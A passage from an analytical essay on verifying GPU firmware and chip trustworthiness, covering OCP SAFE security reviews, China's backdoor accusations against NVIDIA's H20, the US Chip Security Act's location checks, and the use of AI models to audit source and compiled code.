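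The NCSC regarded the problems the centre found as a sign that the arrangement was working. It clearly did work for finding flaws, and knowing about them helped operators limit the danger. It was much less successful at showing which code was running, largely because nobody had made repeatable builds a condition at the start. An overseer negotiating access to GPU firmware should ask for the build tools along with the source, and require the maker to produce a matching build for every release.

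### A laboratory's signed report

A government can maintain a dedicated centre for one supplier, but few customers can. Large cloud companies have long demanded their own security reviews. A former Microsoft security chief, writing for IOActive (2023), recalled that Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, had to assess each device and its firmware before using them, and that this became hard to manage as the number of devices grew. Dark Reading reported that only some customers saw the results of such audits.

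The Open Compute Project, through which data-centre companies share hardware designs, launched the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (SAFE) programme in October 2023 to reduce this duplication. A maker chooses a laboratory from an approved list. The laboratory starts with a threat model, a description of who might attack the device and how, and then reviews the firmware. According to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026), the laboratory then produces a confidential full report for the maker and a short, digitally signed one for publication. For parts such as a root of trust, the laboratory can also test resistance to physical attack, ideally after reading the chip's design code.

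The short report identifies the reviewed firmware by its hash. A customer can compare that hash with the one a device reports to check whether a server is running the version the laboratory examined. This is a considerable improvement on NVIDIA's own list of approved hashes, because someone outside NVIDIA has read the code. The customer still has to trust that the laboratory built the firmware from the source code it read, or confirmed in some other way that the two match.

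A SAFE report confirms only that a review took place by a standard method. NCC Group, one of the laboratories, explains that nobody passes or fails, so a customer has to read the report to learn which problems the laboratory found and whether the maker fixed them. The report is easy to misread as a certificate because the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* page calls reviewed devices "approved", and Microsoft describes the laboratory's statement as attesting to the quality of the component.

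Caliptra, the open root of trust for chips, went through such a review. NCC Group found 26 vulnerabilities, which the Caliptra team addressed before the report came out. Since Caliptra's designers work in the open, this is good evidence that paid reviewers find flaws that go unnoticed when a design is only published. If the firmware had been closed, no outsider could have checked NCC Group's work.

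The maker also chooses and pays the laboratory. This matters little if the concern is accidental flaws, since an honest maker wants to find them. The risk is much greater when a supplier is under pressure from its government, because the supplier could withhold part of the code. Huawei's headquarters withheld code from British reviewers for years, although the reviewers had not asked for less.

### Back doors in the H20

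When Chinese regulators questioned NVIDIA about its H20 chip in 2025, they had only the company's word to rely on. The H20 is a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA designed for China to comply with American export rules. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over concerns that the chip could be tracked and switched off remotely. Fortune (2025) reported that officials demanded that NVIDIA explain "backdoor safety risks" and provide relevant materials. According to CyberInsider, the regulator wanted technical documentation but did not say which back doors it suspected.

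NVIDIA denied that its GPUs had backdoors, and its chief security officer, David Reber, repeated the denial in a blog post on 5 August (Sun, 2025). In the post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he wrote that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

The denial is plausible, because the discovery of a back door could ruin NVIDIA's business worldwide. But a company under secret orders from its government would say the same thing. The accusation is also open to doubt, because Beijing had its own reasons to discourage purchases of American chips. Neither side appears to have published evidence that an outsider could test.

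If a back door exists, the regulator could show it fairly easily by demonstrating it on an ordinary H20, and independent engineers could repeat the demonstration on chips they had bought themselves. It is much harder to show that there is no back door, because each kind of evidence covers only some of the places where one might be.

| Evidence | What it could rule out | What would remain possible |
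|---|---|---|
| A recording of all network traffic from a test server | Openly reporting a location during the test | A function that waits for a later date or signal |
| Firmware source, matched to the shipped file | A hidden function in that version, if reviewers read it well | A hidden circuit, or a change in a later version |
| Attestation reports from chips in use | Firmware different from the version reviewed | A fault in the part that takes the measurements |
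| The chip's design, compared with images of sample chips | Extra circuits in those samples | Extra circuits in other chips |

NVIDIA could supply most of this in confidence, through a centre like the one in Banbury. China would then have strong evidence about the firmware and weaker evidence about the chip. Other countries would have to decide whether to believe either party's account of the results.

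The owner of a Chinese data centre can meanwhile guard against remote commands to its H20 chips without settling the argument. An H20 communicates through its server, so a remote command would have to pass through the server's network connections. A gateway that blocks everything the owner has not approved should stop the command, but it would not stop a timer inside the chip, which would need no command.

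NVIDIA signs the firmware and supplies the drivers, so it could also disable chips by issuing an update, if the owners installed it. A denial of back doors does not cover this ordinary means of control. Owners who first test each update on a few isolated machines would probably notice one that did this.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chinese complaint came while the US Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to help track their chips. Members introduced the bill in May 2025 to stop companies smuggling advanced AI chips into China. As of 4 December 2026, it was close to becoming law.

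The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the chip security bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that senators planned to add it to the annual defence bill with two other measures on chip exports. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had signalled support. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described this as the last approval needed to attach the measures. Congress still had to pass the defence bill.

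The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would not necessarily require makers to add anything to their chips, because it lists several ways to comply, including inspections of the site where the chips are supposed to be and regular certification by an American company that controls them. The most technical option is a location check by ping, in which a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply.

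The reply time limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds to arrive, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. Other delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. The check also needs proof that the right chip replied. This is normally a signature made with a key inside the chip, so a stolen key would defeat the check, as it would defeat attestation.

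Whether this is practical is disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported in November that NVIDIA representatives had told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, that chip tracking is feasible. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the report.

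NVIDIA has publicly objected that compulsory controls would weaken security. Notebookcheck quotes the company calling them a "gift to hackers", and CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* notes that Reber cited the Clipper Chip as a warning. The US government promoted this encryption chip in the 1990s, and it had a built-in way for officials to read messages. A researcher found a flaw in that mechanism in 1994, and the government later abandoned the project.

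Supporters such as FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group, reply that smuggling is already doing harm. They cite a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled NVIDIA chips.

The Clipper comparison is much more convincing against a remote off switch than against a location check. An intruder who took over an off switch could shut down a data centre, while one who fooled a location check would mainly learn or falsify where chips were. Still, a ping function in firmware has to accept outside messages and use one of the chip's secret keys, and similar code in management controllers has contained serious flaws. If the firmware were closed, foreign customers also could not confirm that the function did nothing else. Publishing that part of the code, with a build anyone could repeat, would answer much of NVIDIA's objection and some of China's.

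NVIDIA has meanwhile moved towards tracking by agreement. Faisal reports that NVIDIA will require specialist GPU rental companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. The requirement doesn't contradict the 2025 denial, because the customers know about the software. It shows that a chip maker can add tracking in software above the chip, where owners are more likely to see it.

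### Reasons to keep code closed

Chip makers have a real interest in keeping their code secret. Firmware and compilers contain years of work on making chips faster, and rivals could learn from it. Some of the code may belong to other suppliers, whose contracts forbid the chip maker to publish it. But AMD competes with NVIDIA while publishing its compiler and libraries, and Intel publishes its TDX module. Confidential review also protects most trade secrets. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to choose reviewers carefully, but a weak reason to refuse review altogether.

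Another worry is that published code helps attackers. NVIDIA's driver source helped the GPUBreach researchers, but the same group also defeated NVIDIA's error correction despite its secrecy. Publication helps attackers most when no defenders are reading the code, so a maker that opens old code would be wise to have it reviewed first and fix what the reviewers find.

The best-supported objection is that ordinary failures higher in the software stack, such as exposed monitoring tools, weak logins and late driver updates, do more damage. An overseer with a limited budget who mainly fears outside intruders should deal with these before asking for firmware source code. But good passwords and prompt updates don't restrain a dishonest operator or a supplier that ships a hidden function in a genuine update. Access to source code also takes years to arrange, as it did with Huawei, so an overseer who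 may need it later has to ask early.

### More code than people can read

Opening all the code achieves little if there is too much for anyone to read. The British board called the scale and complexity of Huawei's products one of the greatest challenges for its centre, which relied on automated tools to scan them.

Readers of public code can miss critical flaws. The source code of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, has been public since the 1990s. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used AI models from OpenAI and Google. Nobody is known to have reported them earlier.

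The repair was less orderly than the discovery. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that word leaked early and that organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no widespread attacks. Millions of people run PHP, and each had to install the update. A flaw in GPU firmware would affect fewer owners, but they would all have to wait for NVIDIA to write and sign the fix.

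AI has made this kind of reading much cheaper. Lebar's agents found compiler bugs by reading source code for a few hours, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a centre with 39 vetted specialists. People still have to sort the real bugs from the mistaken reports, and a model that is good at finding accidental errors may be worse at spotting malicious code written to look innocent.

Confidential reviewers can use the same tools, though a maker may refuse to let them send its source code to an AI company's servers, particularly if that company is also designing chips. Running an open-weight model inside the review centre would avoid this problem, but the model would be somewhat weaker.

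There is less evidence on how well AI can read closed executables. In February 2026 the software company Quesma hid back doors in several open-source programs, compiled them and gave AI models the usual tools for analysing machine code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found the back doors 49% of the time, and most models also wrongly flagged clean programs. Newer models are considerably more capable, but the test used ordinary processor code, for which good tools and many examples exist. NVIDIA's GPU instructions are largely undocumented, and its firmware is even harder to obtain in a readable form.

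If models learn to read compiled code well, keeping the source secret will protect makers less, because attackers will be able to find flaws without it. Honest reviewers would gain less than attackers wherever a licence forbids reverse engineering, as AMD's does for its GPU firmware. A maker unwilling to publish its source could at least publish the firmware unencrypted, as Apple did for its AI servers, and allow reverse engineering for security research.
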